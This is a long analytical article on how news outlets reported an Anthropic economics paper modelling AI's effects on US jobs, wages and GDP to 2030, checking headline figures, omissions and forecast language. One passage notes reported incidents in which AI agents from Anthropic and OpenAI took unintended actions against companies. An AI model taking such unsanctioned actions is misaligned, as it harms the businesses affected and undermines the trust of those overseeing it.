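Compensating knowledge workers would be harder in a case that the economists describe in a footnote. AI spreads and improves as in the substantial scenario, but it automates 90 percent of the work it does and creates no new tasks for people, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and compensation would use up 84 percent of the gain. No headline reported this case, but it may be more worrying than the extreme scenario, in which there is at least plenty to share.

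### The electrician and the nurse

Ferreira's quotation about new careers is accurate, but it comes from Anthropic's web page, not from the paper's results. The passage refers to coders and call center workers as an illustration. The model has only two groups of occupations and doesn't include specific jobs such as coder, electrician or nurse, so it can't predict that people will move from one of these jobs to another.

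The sentence also covers both the substantial and the extreme scenario, but Ferreira's headline pairs it with the $44.4 trillion figure. In the substantial scenario, fairly few people are involved. Anthropic's chart of where workers end up, whose figures match that scenario, shows 2.5 percent of all workers displaced from knowledge work by 2030, with 1.8 percent already in a new occupation.

The illustration works for electricians, because the paper counts construction among the occupations that AI does not directly affect, but not for registered nurses, because the model counts them as knowledge workers. Nursing assistants and home health aides are not counted as knowledge workers, because they are in a different official category, healthcare support. A coder who retrained as a registered nurse would therefore still be a knowledge worker in the model. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers'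 wages are 11.5 percent below the no-AI path, while wages in the group AI does not directly affect are a third above it.

The same slip appears in the paper's remark that a software engineer does not become "an electrician or a nurse at once". It is more noticeable on the web page, where the nurse is also Anthropic's main example of a job that AI will change. Tom's Guide repeated both uses of the example, first describing which parts of nursing AI could take over and then listing nursing among the "less AI-exposed occupations".

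Moving registered nurses to the other group would barely change the results, because they are only about 2 percent of US workers. The sentence is also reasonable as a description of the real world, since nurses do a lot of physical work that AI can't do and are surely less exposed than programmers. The problem is the model's dividing line, which puts nurses and programmers in the same group and gives them the same wage.

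The more serious problem with the quotation is that the model understates how much pay workers would lose by switching occupations. A displaced worker in the model may search for a long time, but once an employer in the other group hires them, they immediately earn that group's full wage. A 45-year-old programmer who becomes an electrician is paid like every other electrician from the first day. Korinek and colleagues list this among their caveats and cite research in which displaced workers who find new jobs lose 10 to 20 percent of their earnings, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

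## The jobs headline: what "one in five" refers to

Headlines about jobs used the figure "one in five". *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026), a graphic feature in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, appeared on 22 September with "in four years" at the end of its headline. The Indian business outlet NDTV Profit used a shorter version in a headline, which mentioned the loss of one in five jobs but didn't specify which jobs.

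Only the extreme scenario has a jobs figure near one in five, and that figure covers knowledge work. Across the whole economy, the number of jobs in that scenario is about one-twelfth lower than it would be without AI, so leaving out "white-collar" makes the loss sound more than twice as large.

### Two figures near 20 percent

"One in five" could refer to either of two results in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Unemployment among knowledge workers reaches 17.9 percent, and knowledge-work employment, as a share of the labor force, ends 21.5 percent below its mid-2026 level.

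The 17.9 percent is an unemployment rate, which counts people who are looking for work, while the 21.5 percent is based on employment, which counts jobs that people hold. If an insurer cuts a claims clerk's job and the clerk becomes a bus driver, the lost job is part of the 21.5 percent, but the clerk is not part of the 17.9 percent. The unemployment rate also includes the 2.9 percent of knowledge workers who would be unemployed even without AI, so AI accounts for 15 of the 17.9 points.

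The paper's abstract uses the unemployment figure ("nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed"). Jassem's headline is about jobs, so the employment figure fits it better, and the headline describes that figure accurately. "Four years" is close enough to the three and a half years between mid-2026 and January 2030, though most of the loss comes in the last two years. "White-collar" is a fair translation of "cognitive occupations", even if the official categories behind the term also include supermarket cashiers and nurses. The line under the headline mentions "three levels of AI disruption", which at least tells readers there are other scenarios.

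NDTV Profit's headline is wrong whichever figure it used. If it used the employment figure, it applied a loss in one group of occupations to all occupations. If it used the figure in the abstract, it also reported unemployment as job losses.

### Counting all the jobs

In the extreme scenario, 88.1 of every 100 people in the labor force have a job, compared with 96.2 without AI:

(96.2 − 88.1) ÷ 96.2 ≈ 0.084

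That is 8.4 percent, or about one job in twelve. (The labor force grows by about 1 percent over the period, so the actual number of jobs falls a little less, by roughly 7 percent.)

The next table divides the labor force into people with knowledge jobs, people with other jobs and unemployed people. The unemployment row comes directly from the paper. The other rows follow from the size of the two groups and the changes in employment. One column adds up to 101 because of rounding.

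| Of every 100 people in the labor force, January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed in knowledge work | 60 | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| Employed in other occupations | 36 | 36 | 38 | 41 |
| Unemployed | 4 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

In the extreme scenario, knowledge work loses 13 jobs for every 100 people in the labor force, and the other occupations gain 5. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so knowledge work would lose around 22 million jobs and the other occupations would gain 8 or 9 million, for a net loss of about 14 million. If one in five of all jobs disappeared, the loss would be about 33 million.

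About 10 of the 12 unemployed people in the last column come from knowledge work. Together with the 47 who still have knowledge jobs, they make up a group of 57, and 10 out of 57 is the abstract's "nearly one in five". The group started with about 62 members and shrinks because the model stops counting people as knowledge workers once they find a job in another occupation.

In the extreme scenario, finding work becomes easier for people outside knowledge work. Their unemployment rate is normally 5.4 percent, higher than that of knowledge workers, and by the same arithmetic it falls to about 4 percent. Anthropic mentions this fall in a chart heading on its web page, but an electrician who read that one in five jobs would be gone could not have guessed it.

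In the substantial scenario, unemployment is 4.5 percent among knowledge workers and 4.6 percent overall. Knowledge workers still have slightly less unemployment than average, even though the scenario is about the automation of knowledge work, because they start from a much lower rate. Their rate rises by more than half, while the overall rate rises by 0.8 points.

That rise is a better guide to AI's effect in the model than the 4.6 percent itself, because the model's normal rate is lower than the official US rate. The official rate was already 4.2 percent in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, an article for Fortune. Comparing the model's result with that rate shows only half of the increase that the model attributes to AI. The article was about McCrory, one of the paper's five economists, who had written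 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market".

Most of the job losses in the substantial scenario need not involve layoffs, either. In the model, about 0.6 percent of knowledge workers leave their jobs and start looking for new ones each month in normal times, or more than 7 percent a year. Employment in knowledge work falls by only 3.9 percent in three and a half years, so employers could make nearly all of that cut by not replacing people who leave. Unemployment still rises because those who leave find fewer openings. In the extreme scenario, employers cut jobs much faster than people leave, especially in the final year, and the remaining cuts in the model are layoffs.

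The public's expectations are also much milder than the headline. The survey answers imply a median unemployment rate of 4.6 percent among knowledge workers. A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply a rate of about 8 percent or more, but even 8 percent is less than half the rate in the extreme scenario.

### NPR's 14 percent

NPR used a different number for the same scenario, with "nearly 14% of workers losing their jobs to AI" and fewer than half of them finding new ones. The paper's main results include no such figure, but it is possible to reconstruct it. Knowledge work makes up 62.4 percent of employment, and 21.5 percent of it disappears:

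0.624 × 0.215 ≈ 0.134

So about 13.4 percent of all workers lose a knowledge job. Anthropic's chart of where workers end up seems to use the same calculation. In the substantial scenario, knowledge-work employment falls 3.9 percent, and the multiplication gives 2.4 percent of all workers, close to the chart's 2.5 percent.

The second half of NPR's sentence fits as well. Total employment in the extreme scenario is down by 8.4 percent, so people who have moved to another occupation account for about 5 of the 13.4 points, or a little under 40 percent of those displaced. In the substantial scenario, they account for 1.8 of the 2.5 points, or about 70 percent. The match isn't perfect, since most people would round 13.4 down to 13. NPR probably took its number from the extreme version of the chart, which may use a slightly different starting point.

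NPR's figure and Jassem's are compatible, because a loss of 21.5 percent of knowledge jobs is a loss of 13 or 14 percent of all jobs, before counting the jobs that other occupations add. NPR was right to give a general audience the share of all jobs. It also said that some of the displaced find work, so readers could see that the lasting loss is smaller than 14 percent. NDTV Profit's headline left out both the share of all jobs and the fact that some of the displaced find work.

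"Less than half of them finding new ones" describes January 2030, when the model stops. Displacement is then close to its fastest, and many of the people counted as jobless have been looking for only a few months. Readers could easily take the phrase to mean that the others never work again, but the model doesn't cover what happens after January 2030.

They would probably wait a long time, though, because searching outside one's own group is only 4 percent as effective in this scenario as searching within it. Hiring per job seeker also has a ceiling of 0.76 a month, however many openings there are. The chance of such a person finding a job in another occupation is therefore at most:

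0.04 × 0.76 ≈ 0.03

That is 3 percent a month, in an economy where restaurants and builders badly need staff. Normally, about 23 percent of all unemployed people find a job each month. Openings in knowledge work don't help much either, because overstaffed employers don't replace the people who leave.

The value of 0.04 is a choice, far below the 0.17 of normal times, and the evidence for it is thin. Korinek and colleagues point out that managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office staff, and that a value fitted to managers and professionals alone would be about 0.09. They go lower because they expect switching to be harder when much of a group is searching at once for jobs that other employers have not yet created. That is plausible, but switching could also get easier if employers who can't fill their vacancies lower their requirements or train people themselves. The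 paper's two robustness tests vary the supply of capital and the speed at which pay adjusts, so they don't show how much unemployment would fall if switching were easier.

### Losing the job or losing the pay

The pay test matters most for the headline because it shows that nearly everyone could keep their job with the same AI. The table shows the extreme scenario when the gap between knowledge workers' actual pay and their market-clearing pay closes faster or more slowly than in the main version.

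| Extreme scenario, January 2030 | Gap closes at once | Half each year (main version) | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, knowledge workers, percent | 2.6 | 17.9 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers, percent | 3.1 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
| Knowledge-work employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −1.3 | −21.5 | −25.9 | −28.5 |
| Wages of knowledge workers, percent against the no-AI path | −42.2 | −11.5 | −2.9 | +2.8 |

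In the first column, AI does as much work as in the others, but only about one knowledge job in 77 disappears. Overall unemployment is lower than it would be without AI. An accountant in this economy keeps her job but earns 42 percent less than she otherwise would.

Knowledge workers as a group lose more income when pay adjusts faster. Their combined pay (wages multiplied by employment) is more than 40 percent below the no-AI path when pay adjusts at once, 31 percent below in the main version, and a little over a quarter below when pay adjusts slowest. A low unemployment rate could therefore accompany the largest loss of income, and a newspaper that reported only the jobs figures would miss that loss.

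The first column reflects an extreme assumption about pay, however, and the evidence is mostly against it. Employers usually change base pay about once a year and rarely cut it in money terms, so if pay falls only through inflation, a large gap takes around a decade to close. Korinek and colleagues think this suggests that pay for people who keep their jobs adjusts at a speed close to the last column. Pay for new hires is much more flexible and follows productivity almost one for one. Korinek and colleagues assume that half the gap closes each year because employers cut pay when a shock is large and clearly permanent. Their examples are 2009 and 2020, when pay cuts became common, and 2021 to 2023, when inflation reduced real wages by several percent within two years.

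If that reasoning is right, 17.9 percent is not an especially alarming choice. Someone who accepts the extreme scenario's other assumptions but doubts that employers would cut office pay this quickly should expect higher unemployment, up to about one in four knowledge workers. The assumed twentyfold rise in AI's share of work and the assumed difficulty of changing occupation deserve more suspicion.

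In the substantial scenario, how quickly pay adjusts makes little difference, because fewer people have to move to other work. In the version where pay adjusts most slowly, unemployment rises from 4.5 to 5.4 percent among knowledge workers and from 4.6 to 5.2 percent overall.

### How much the economists invited the headline

Korinek and colleagues put "one in five" in their abstract and again in their conclusions. In the main text, they call the 17.9 percent "stunning" and "far above any postwar rate in the United States". The press did not distort their paper by picking out this number.

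The abstract also reports unemployment for different groups of workers in the two scenarios. For the modest scenario, it gives a rise of a tenth of a point among all workers, but for the extreme scenario, it gives only the figure for knowledge workers. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily think that unemployment is about 4 percent in one scenario and almost 20 percent in the other, when the rates for all workers are 3.9 and 11.9 percent. Including the 11.9 percent figure in the abstract would have made NDTV Profit's mistake less likely.

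The remark about postwar rates has a similar problem, because it compares one group's unemployment rate with rates for the whole country. The comparable figure is 11.9 percent, which is still very high. Korinek and colleagues note that annual unemployment peaked at slightly below 10 percent after the global financial crisis and at about 8 percent in the Covid-19 recession.

This comparison supports Business Today's *Rapid AI growth threatens to unemployment spike beyond historic recession levels* (2026), which the Indian magazine published on 10 September. Anthropic's web page uses the milder phrase "beyond typical recessionary levels". "Historic" is accurate for annual averages since the Second World War, but the monthly rate came close to 15 percent in April 2020, and unemployment in the Great Depression was about twice the extreme scenario's level. The headline makes its claim conditional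 on rapid AI growth. An earlier headline from the same day, Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* (2026), ends with "jobs crisis looms" and has no condition. The "mass unemployment" in the Euronews headline is vaguer than either, but it is a reasonable name for a rate of 12 percent. That rate would also put the US at the low end of the 10 to 20 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of.

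There is still a good argument for leading with knowledge workers rather than the overall rate. The 11.9 percent figure averages a group with high unemployment and one with less unemployment than usual, so it describes neither well. "One job in twelve" has the same weakness, since it subtracts new jobs in kitchens and on building sites from lost office jobs, and in this scenario most people who lost office jobs have not moved into the new ones. For an office worker who wants to know what the extreme scenario would mean, Jassem's "one in five white-collar jobs" is the most useful of these numbers.

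## What the model leaves out: Gizmodo's criticism and others

On the day of the release, the technology site Gizmodo published *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030*. The headline points to a worse outcome than 18 percent unemployment among knowledge workers, ending with "Leaves Off the 'Everybody Dies' Outcome".

The evening before, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), had written on Twitter that the odds of AI killing all humans in the next decade were above 10 percent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios counted three Anthropic researchers who warned of an existential threat that night. Gizmodo argued that if the company's staff believe this, the outcomes missing from its chart are as noteworthy as the ones on it.

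Gizmodo criticizes the model for omitting the possibility that everyone dies, but doesn't mention smaller catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on the power grid. It also complains that the model leaves out what would happen to workers and the economy if an AI bubble burst.

Gizmodo asks whether the risk of extinction is in the model and whether Anthropic addresses it, and answers no to both. The first answer is right. The second is too strong, because Korinek and colleagues name "catastrophic risks" first among the forces they omit, and write that any of these forces could be important in any scenario. Anthropic also lists "possible catastrophic risks" in the disclaimer at the bottom of its web page. Axios told its readers about the omission, and Nolan quoted the disclaimer. (Further down the same newsletter, Nolan reported the 10 percent warning in an item about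 a Senate investigation, without connecting the two.)

Catastrophic risks are mentioned, but neither the paper nor the web page explains which catastrophes are meant, how likely they are or how they would affect the results. Korinek and colleagues separate these risks from a second group of omissions that they may examine in later versions, so they don't seem to plan to add the catastrophic risks.

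The article is less reliable on the model's results. Gizmodo describes the extreme end as an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment. In the paper's extreme scenario, the economy is 40 percent larger than in mid-2026 and unemployment is 11.9 percent. Gizmodo's numbers probably come from the scenario explorer with its settings at their limits.

### What the omission changes

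The model's results can be correct even though it leaves out catastrophe. A mortgage calculator gives the correct monthly payment without accounting for the chance that the house will burn down. Similarly, it can be true that GDP would be a third higher if AI did 30 percent of the economy's work and no catastrophe happened, even if a catastrophe is likely.

The omission does weaken claims about all the scenarios together. A heading on Anthropic's web page reads "AI grows the economy in every scenario", but this is close to an assumption. In all three scenarios, AI works and does no great harm. The model also calculates the productivity effect by multiplying numbers that are never negative, so AI can raise productivity or leave it unchanged but can't reduce it. Unemployment offsets part of the gain, but it doesn't come close to erasing it in any version the economists report. In the extreme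 scenario, GDP is 36.6 percent above the no-AI path if knowledge workers' pay adjusts at once, 32.4 percent in the main version and 29.2 percent if pay adjusts very slowly.

The web page also has a heading that begins "The pie will grow, but a larger share might go to capital". The heading uses "will" for growth but "might" for distribution, although both depend on the assumptions in the same way.

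A decent defense of the omission is that labor economists have no special knowledge about extinction, and ordinary budget forecasts leave out nuclear war too. But unlike most budget forecasters, these economists have colleagues who put the chance of the catastrophe they left out above 10 percent in a decade. The omission matters most for the extreme scenario, which was behind most of the headlines. Anthropic expects that this scenario would require AI that improves itself, and Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, had argued three years earlier that the futures with the largest economic gains also seem most likely to threaten humanity.

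Adding the risk of extinction to the GDP figures would make it look like a mild recession, because GDP counts lost output but not lost lives. Suppose Hubinger's 10 percent is spread evenly over ten years. About 3.6 percent then falls between mid-2026 and January 2030, and the expected GDP of the extreme scenario drops from $44.4 trillion to $42.8 trillion, which is still 28 percent above the no-AI path.

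### How a co-author weighed growth against extinction

Economists do have a way to include the loss of human life in their models. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagined a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone 10 percent richer but carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity.

American policymakers' usual figures put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, or roughly six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of losing it therefore costs 6 percent of a year's consumption, less than the 10 percent gain, so it pays to start. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the cost and the gain are then equal. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses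 its appeal:

| How quickly extra consumption loses its appeal | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent |

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year costs 12 percent of consumption, and in all three cases the best choice is never to start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The paper is useful for its method, which shows what people would have to believe about risk for a given amount of growth to be worth it.

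The method can also be applied to the 2026 scenarios. With a risk aversion of 2, the benefit that people get from life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. That gives a benefit of 6 today. If the extreme scenario made everyone permanently 32.4 percent richer, the gain would be worth this much risk of extinction:

1 − 6 ÷ (7 − 1/1.324) ≈ 0.039

The break-even risk is about 4 percent for the extreme scenario, 1.3 percent for the substantial one and 0.3 percent for the modest one. The other two rows of the table give almost the same answers, because attitudes to wealth matter less when the gains are this small. The calculation is rough, since it overstates AI's benefits by treating all extra GDP as consumption and understates them by ignoring faster growth after January 2030. But with this formula, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of no more than one in seven.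 Someone who accepts Hubinger's odds would therefore conclude that the extreme scenario alone doesn't justify the risk, and would need to expect enormous further gains to change their mind.

Medicine is the main exception. People may value a cure for cancer far more than a bigger television, and Jones (2025) found that even quite cautious people would accept a 25 percent risk if AI halved death rates.

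Anthropic could have added a row of break-even risks under the GDP figures, using a co-author's published method. Other economists have already examined scenarios of existential risk and economic growth together, as in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

Smaller catastrophes would be easier to include, because they would show up in GDP. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent from Covid-19. The loss from an AI-related disaster on that scale would be more than twice the modest scenario's 1.6 percent gain and about half of the substantial scenario's. Prevention is expensive too. In most of the cases Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, which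 is more than half of what AI adds in the modest scenario.

Fear of AI could affect the economy even without a disaster. Nolan mentions incidents in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unintended actions against companies, and suggests that the damage to trust might slow adoption. In the model, slower adoption would mean a lower share of use and smaller effects on GDP and jobs.

### Spending, finance and policy

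The model's most important economic omission is probably the fall in spending after layoffs. Nolan raised it on the second day, objecting that the model calculates GDP from the supply side without accounting for whether anyone is "actually able to buy what's being produced".

Everything an economy produces is somebody's income, so people in the extreme scenario could together afford to buy its output. Total income is a third higher, but more of it goes to people who may not spend it. Knowledge workers' combined pay is 31 percent below the no-AI path, and capital income is 81 percent above it. An accountant who loses her job stops eating out that week, while a shareholder with a larger dividend may leave it in the account. Restaurants then lose customers and lay off staff, who cut their own spending. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral.

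Including the omitted effect would lower GDP and raise unemployment in the extreme scenario. It could also shrink the scenario's best result, the 33.6 percent rise in wages outside knowledge work, because that rise depends on demand for cooks and builders growing in step with GDP. The "blue-collar boom" is therefore one of the results that the omission inflates most.

Several reviewers asked Anthropic to be clearer that the model leaves out the extra demand from data center construction. Building all the new capital in the extreme scenario would employ a great many people before 2030 and might make up for some of the spending lost to layoffs, though it would also push up prices and interest rates. In the substantial scenario, which has few layoffs, construction could easily add more demand than the layoffs remove.

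Financial disruption would mostly lower the paper's estimates. A crash would make capital scarce, and the paper's capital test gives an idea of the effect. In that test, the GDP gain falls from 8.3 to 6.4 percent in the substantial scenario and by about a third in the extreme one. But the test leaves AI's progress unchanged, and a real crash would slow that too, because AI companies need investors' money to build and train their systems.

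The bubble Gizmodo describes might be most likely to burst in the modest scenario. Capital income there is only 3.1 percent above the no-AI path, a gain of roughly $400 billion a year spread across all owners of capital. Investors who had paid share prices that assumed something like the extreme scenario would be badly disappointed. The modest scenario looks calm partly because the model doesn't include share prices, so it can't show them falling.

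A separate item in Nolan's newsletter had some evidence on this point. Ramp's data showed that the price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies charge for, had fallen 41 percent since March, from about $1.15 to $0.68. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, said a price war would make it harder for the companies to profit from tokens alone. Cheaper AI should speed up adoption, but it is bad for investors who bought shares expecting high prices.

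The model also leaves out how expected growth affects saving. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. In a footnote to the paper, Korinek and colleagues write that this effect could raise the return to capital "substantially" and promise to add it in a future version. Including it would move the results toward the scarce-capital case, with a smaller gain in GDP and lower pay.

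Policy responses could push the economy in different directions. Axios mentioned opposition to data centers and demands to pause AI development, either of which would reduce AI's share of work and move the economy toward the modest scenario. Retraining would lower unemployment by making it easier to change occupations. Income support would help prevent the spending spiral, but taxes on capital to pay for it could discourage investment.

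The 11.9 percent unemployment rate is what the model gives if the government does nothing, and such inaction is hard to imagine after the aid programs of 2020. Leaving out policy is still reasonable in a first version, because governments need to know the size of a problem before they choose a response. Nolan points to a July open letter in which more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Acemoglu, urged policymakers to prioritize research into AI's economic effects.

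### Robots and self-improving AI

In their paper, Korinek and colleagues do not allow for any rapid advance in robotics. This is a much broader exclusion than the one Anthropic describes on its web page, where it writes that it did not include scenarios with "hyper-capable robots", a phrase that sounds like science fiction.

Better robots would raise GDP further but worsen the outlook for workers. If robots could cook, drive and lay bricks, employers would be less short of people for physical work, so pay there would rise less and people who lost office jobs would have fewer jobs to move into. The pay rises in the model also make this more likely, because a restaurant that has to pay its cooks a third more has a good reason to buy a machine. The effect by January 2030 would probably be limited, because three and a half years is a short time to manufacture enough robots. It could be decisive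 soon afterward, and the economists give robotics as their main reason for ending the scenarios in 2030.

The last major omission is the loop in which AI research produces better AI, which then does more research. In the model, a fixed share of GDP goes to research at any given time, so a richer economy does more research. In the extreme scenario, this would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, but the gain takes decades to build up and is only 0.6 percent by 2030. Those ideas make workers more productive but don't improve AI.

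The model leaves out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their innovation effects "likely a lower bound" and note that the model cannot generate explosive growth. Korinek also co-wrote a 2026 paper on this kind of research-driven acceleration. Adding the loop would raise GDP and bring the job losses forward. It would change the extreme scenario less than the other two, because the economists treat the gains from self-improvement as already "hard-coded" into the assumed productivity of AI. In the other two scenarios, modest progress in 2027 might lead to faster progress by 2029.

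### What the reviewers still object to

On its web page, Anthropic thanks 18 economists for detailed comments and then lists criticisms that remain open, without naming who made each one. One is that the extreme scenario is better read as a thought experiment. The page gives no basis for attributing this view to Moll, even though he bet against explosive growth.

Planners are meant to prepare for a scenario, whereas a thought experiment only shows how a mechanism behaves under extreme conditions. If these reviewers are right, the $44.4 trillion and the "one in five" mainly describe how the model behaves. The journalists who put the numbers in headlines presented them as a possible future.

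Other reviewers thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data. The paper partly supports this view. Korinek and colleagues call their starting figure for AI's reach, 14 percent of tasks, "conservative". They based it on data from late 2025, excluded tasks for which people rarely use Claude, and gave half weight to use that only assists a worker. The modest scenario then keeps the productivity gain fixed until 2030, as if AI tools would get no better at the work they already do. If the true starting point is higher, all three scenarios begin too low, and the modest one may be closer to a standstill than to a cautious estimate.

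The most fundamental objection is that occupations exposed to AI might grow. When a law firm can review contracts more cheaply, its clients may want so many more reviews that it needs more lawyers. This is almost impossible in the model because of its assumption that demand for a task rises only half a percent when the task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to others, so the firm ends up needing less labor.

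That value of 0.5 is the same in all three scenarios, and the paper's robustness tests do not vary it, although published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. By the paper's equations, knowledge employment in the modest scenario would grow only if the value were above about 2.4. If AI also created one new human task for every task it automated, as technology roughly did between 1947 and 1987, any value above 1 would be enough, and some published estimates are that high. Knowledge workers would then not have to leave their occupations, and much of the unemployment in the jobs headlines would disappear. The reviewers' doubt is therefore a more serious problem for those headlines than the omission of recessions or robots.

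Reviewers also complained that the model does not follow individual workers and can describe the harm of losing a job only very coarsely. This makes the results look too mild, because an average does not distinguish an analyst who finds work in a month from one who loses her house.

### Anthropic's interest in the results

In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a paper in which AI might add $10.9 trillion to the economy, nearly all of it going to owners of capital, may have helped the sale. In *How do you price the end of the world?*, an article for the news site Semafor, Hoffman and Goswami (2026) discussed the extinction warnings as a possible risk for investors in the coming Anthropic and OpenAI offerings. Axios, Nolan and Gizmodo didn't mention the offering in their reports on the paper, though Gizmodo joked about the communications staff who had to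 release an economic model the morning after a colleague's warning.

In January, Fortune (2026) had already questioned the commercial motives behind a long essay by Dario Amodei on AI's dangers. It called the essay as much a "marketing message" as a prophecy, because the safety measures he recommends also make Anthropic's products more attractive to businesses. It added that this did not make him insincere. The same suspicion applies to the extreme scenario, because describing mass unemployment among office workers also implies that the product is very capable.

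Only some of the omissions serve Anthropic's interest, however. Leaving out extinction, financial crashes and falling demand makes AI look better, but the economists also left out robots and the research loop, both of which would have produced bigger growth figures for investors. A company that wanted only to impress shareholders would not have included a modest scenario in which its technology adds 1.6 percent to GDP.

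The inputs are a better place to look for bias, particularly those Anthropic measured itself. The productivity figures are evidence against bias. Earlier Anthropic research, which McCrory co-wrote, estimated from conversations with Claude that AI makes people about five times as productive at a task (1.6 in logarithms). Korinek and colleagues relied on field trials and evidence from leading firms, and started their scenarios at 0.30 to 0.45 on the same scale. Even the extreme scenario reaches only half of Anthropic's earlier estimate by 2030.

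The automation shares deserve more suspicion because the evidence for them comes from Anthropic's classification of its own customers' conversations, and users of other AI systems may hand over less of their work. A lower share would mean fewer displaced workers and less income for owners of capital. Readers who distrust the shares can change them in the scenario explorer, an option most companies don't offer with research about their own products.

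## Scenario or forecast: the authors' words and the reporters' words

Korinek and colleagues write in the second paragraph of their introduction, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They say the scenarios are meant to make the consequences of different assumptions comparable. Published estimates of AI's economic effects come from very different models, so when two economists disagree, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about AI or about how an economy works. If both use the same model, any difference between their results comes only from their assumptions about AI.

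In their conclusions, the economists add that none of the three scenarios can yet be ruled out and that preparing for disruption seems prudent. Neither statement requires a view about which scenario is likely, since it can make sense to prepare for something you don't expect to happen.

Anyone who wants a forecast from the paper has to supply the missing probabilities, and the result depends heavily on them. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the average GDP gain is 14 percent and average unemployment is 6.8 percent. Those averages fall to 7.7 percent and 5 percent if the extreme scenario has one chance in ten and the other two split the rest evenly. The paper doesn't support either set of probabilities.

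Some of the paper's language does sound like forecasting. In the first sentence, the economists write that AI is likely to reshape economies profoundly in the coming decade. This is the closest they come to a real forecast, though it has no numbers. Later they refer to "the model's predictions". Economists routinely use this phrase for whatever follows from a model's assumptions, so "the model predicts" is technically correct, but most newspaper readers will take it to mean that someone expects these things to happen.

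A bigger problem is that the disclaimer is missing from both the abstract and the web page. On the page, Anthropic writes that nobody knows yet how AI will reshape the economy, that the explorer is "a tool for thinking" and that the future "is not predetermined". These statements are weaker than the disclaimer, because someone can make a forecast without thinking the future is predetermined, as a meteorologist does when giving an 80 percent chance of rain.

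### "Warns", "projects" and "predicts"

English-language outlets mostly chose their own reporting verb and paired it with "could" or "might". Open Magazine used "warns", which fits the economists' advice to prepare, and told readers that the scenarios were "modelled possibilities".

The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi used "projects" for the extreme scenario's 15 percent growth in a 10 September report with material from the news agency ANI. Statisticians often use "projection" for a calculation that holds only under stated assumptions, so "projects" may be the best single verb for what the model does. But Mathrubhumi and Open Magazine also called the work an "economic outlook", which is almost the same name the International Monetary Fund uses for its regular forecasts. Mathrubhumi quoted the line about the future not being predetermined but left out the one about predictions.

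Pakistan's The News International used the strongest verb of any English headline in *Anthropic's new model predicts how AI could reshape the US economy* (2026). The article appeared on the day of the release and closely resembles NPR's. Both cite nearly 14 percent of workers losing their jobs, growth at more than seven times its current pace and a survey of nearly 11,000 people. NPR was probably the source, but The News International replaced NPR's cautious "seeks to test" with "predicts" and dropped NPR's statement that the authors were not predicting which outcome is more likely.

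Gizmodo also had "predict" in its headline, but its summary of the model's main conclusion, that everything would be fine "in most cases", is more misleading. Anthropic had written that unemployment stays within its historical range "in most scenarios", which means two of the three that the economists chose to present. If they had presented one mild scenario and four severe ones, unemployment would have been historically high in most scenarios, with no change in the real economy. Anthropic's wording makes it easy to mistake the number of scenarios with a given result for the probability of that result.

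### Russian and Chinese reports

Two Russian outlets drew opposite forecasts about pay from the same research. On 11 September, the technology site CNews published *Создатели Claude* (2026) ("The creators of Claude"), whose headline continues "because of the introduction of AI the economy will grow, but wages will fall". On 19 October, Yana Lubnina (2026) told listeners of the radio station Kommersant FM that wages "will rise in any case, but unevenly", in *Главная интрига в том, кто получит долю в пироге куда большего размера* ("The main intrigue is who will get a share of a much bigger pie").

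Each headline is right about part of the results. The average wage ends up above the no-AI path in all three scenarios, while knowledge workers' wages fall clearly below it in the extreme one. The mistake is saying what "will" happen while leaving out the scenario and the group of workers, because the same results can then produce either headline.

CNews handled the disclaimer better than most, but its article contradicts itself. Citing The Guardian, it first reports that Anthropic's analysts "forecast" (*спрогнозировали*) that workers' incomes would almost stop growing by 2030. A few paragraphs later, it reports that the authors "directly stress" that the scenarios "are not forecasts" (*не являются прогнозами*), using a noun with the same root as the earlier verb, and it quotes the sentence about probabilities in full.

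Some of the other reports can reasonably be excused, because Russian journalists use *прогноз* for what English speakers call a forecast, a projection or an outlook, so the word is less of a commitment than "prediction" is in English. But the CNews report shows that a journalist can easily distinguish a scenario from a forecast in Russian.

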